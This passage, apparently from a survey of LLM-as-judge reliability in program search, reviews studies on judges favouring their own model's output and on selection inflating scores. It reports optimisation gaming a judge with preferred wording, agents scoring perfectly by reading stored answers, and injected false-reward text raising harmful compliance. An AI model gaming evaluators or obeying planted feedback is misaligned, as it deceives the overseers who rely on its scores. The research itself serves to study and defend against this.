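*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) provides weaker evidence. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 texts and programs with 150 planted errors. A review in a new session did better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session, so the study does not establish that a new session is better in general.

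These results apply to program search more directly than the essay results do, because here the judge reads code. They matter most for a system like AgentDiscover, whose agent writes programs and decides which to submit within one growing context. A biased agent could submit a bad program or hold back a good one, but it could not change a submitted program's score, because the evaluator runs the code. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends a similar separation between agent and evaluator for agents in general, with the evaluator running as its own process and reading databases and version histories instead of the agent's conversation.

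### Do judges prefer text from their own model?

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier dialogue, but a model judging its own answers can still respond to their familiar style. It may also grade them highly because they are good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers matched better performance. Harmful preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on problems the judge had solved badly.

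Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated quality from preference by holding the writer fixed and changing the judge. Four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers in 9,312 trials. If P(j, f) is the average support that judge j gives to answers from family f, the preference for one's own family is

$$L_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f).$$

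| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

The usual method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked neutral, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The corrected preference is 7.6 percentage points for both. The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgements of the answers, although the two human graders agreed on only two thirds of the items.

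Part of the apparent bias can also come from difficult questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. If s is the probability that the judge chooses the worse answer, its excess self-preference is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{own answer}} - s_{\text{other model's answer}}.$$

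On a set of programming problems, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own failed program with an average probability of 38.7 percent, only 9.0 percentage points higher than the probability it gave to other models' failed programs. Across all the experiments, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference was above this baseline. Most of it evidently came from uncertainty about hard questions, though some models still had a real preference for their own answers on some tasks.

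*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) covers the setting closest to program search. Models predicted whether programs would pass particular tests whose results were already known. When programs failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. This ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B.

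GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. A judge would have a ratio of 20 if it wrongly passed only 10 percent of its own failures and 0.5 percent of other models' failures. The cause may also be a misunderstanding rather than a preference, since a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when judging. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty and the judge's ability, but those controls might not rule out a misreading peculiar to one model. In either case, the judge would miss the errors its own model makes most often. In another of their tests, majority votes among five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

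Chae, Kim and colleagues found no such preference in more recent models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and graded one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar grades.

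The same choices scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt labeled them as the judge's own than when it labeled them as another model's. This differs from Khullar and colleagues' result on code, perhaps because stories leave more room for opinion. The models selected from ready-made sentences, which removed differences in wording, so the experiment cannot rule out the preference that Awuni and colleagues found for text from a judge's own model family.

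If one model writes all the programs in a search and the judge gives each the same bonus, their ranking does not change. A judge's preference for its own model family matters when several models write programs and the judge's grade affects which programs survive, as it can in OpenEvolve. It could also matter with a single model if some of its programs are more typical of it than others. Awuni and colleagues found that the apparent effect of family shrank by 61 percent once they accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge. If a judge favours predictable code, selection could make the population less varied, but none of these experiments tested that in a search.

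### A judge that acts in every round

A judge's errors matter more when selection repeats. Suppose each round produces 20 candidates, and each grade is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error. If both vary normally with standard deviation σ, the highest grade exceeds the average by

$$1.87 \times \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 2.64\,\sigma,$$

and on average half of that lead is quality and half is error. If the error is random, the winner's descendants don't inherit it. But if the error comes from wording that the judge likes, the descendants can inherit the wording and add to it. Over ten rounds with the same amount of variation, quality and misplaced credit would each rise by about 13σ.

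*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a system that rewrites prompts for reviewing contracts. A judge checked whether the reviewing model's explanations agreed with a reference. The search found a prompt that surrounded each explanation with the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the reviewing model was no more precise at finding faults in contracts.

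Wahi also tried to improve a judge that graded code. Four rounds of changes to its grading instructions brought no lasting gain in agreement with the reference grades. Having the judge write its explanation before the grade then raised exact agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, or five more matches among 54 code repositories. That was only three more matches than with the original instructions. A model had produced most of the reference grades.

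Wahi's remedy lets fixed checks overrule the judge. In about 50 rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Wahi's report covers single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that a search can exploit a judge but not how often this happens. Its contract example applies to program search only where a judge's grade affects which programs survive.

### False feedback from an outsider

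*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, EACL 2026) examined feedback that was deliberately corrupted, unlike the feedback in the experiments above. A language model, usually GPT-4.1, repeatedly rewrote an assistant's general instructions to make the assistant's answers score higher for helpfulness. The researchers then measured how often the assistant complied with harmful requests. For each run, they subtracted the starting rate from the highest rate at any of 50 steps.

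With genuine feedback, the change in compliance was −0.02, a slight improvement in safety. Text that falsely reported rewards raised this to 0.23, with compliance rising from 7 to 30 percent at worst. A simple defence called highlighting, which marks the boundary between genuine feedback and other text, reduced the effect to 0.07. Corrupting the scores themselves had a larger effect than the false text.

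The false text also lowered the average helpfulness score from 0.61 to 0.57 during the search, so tracking the genuine scores might have revealed a problem. Zhao and colleagues ran each version once and measured each run at its worst moment, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, the drop from 0.23 to 0.07 is large enough to suggest that clear labels help.

The experiment shows that text can steer a search by looking like feedback. It does not show that models write such text unprompted, since an outsider supplied the false rewards. In a program search with a fixed evaluator, such text could mislead the generator but not raise a program's score. Clear labels could still help OpenEvolve's generator distinguish a judge's comments from a program's messages.

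### When running the program is not enough

Executable evaluators can also reward the wrong thing. In one of Wahi's searches, a rewritten prompt left a judge without any grading criteria, and its replies became unreadable, so ordinary code filled in a mid-range grade for every item. Those grades happened to be closer to the reference than the original judge's, and the system promoted the broken prompt. In another test, agents scored 100 percent when they could read stored answers and 68.1 percent when they could not.

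*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by the company Weco AI of agents that repeatedly ran and revised code. The score used during the search improved without a gain on the real task in 73.8 percent of searches for faster graphics-processor code and 46.8 percent of searches on a set of algorithm problems. As with the hidden-test losses in EvoTrace, these percentages do not show whether model-written feedback played a part.

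Selection also inflates scores when every test is correct but the number of tests is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) defines a program's inflation as its score on the tasks used for selection minus its accuracy on new tasks. The overstated part of a search's gain is

$$\text{inflation of the final program} - \text{inflation of the starting program}.$$

For example, suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and each is tested on its own random batch of 100 questions. The best score will average about 87 percent, although no prompt is better than the others. A researcher who credited the winning prompt's feedback with those seven points would be mistaken, and testing the prompt on new questions would reveal the error.
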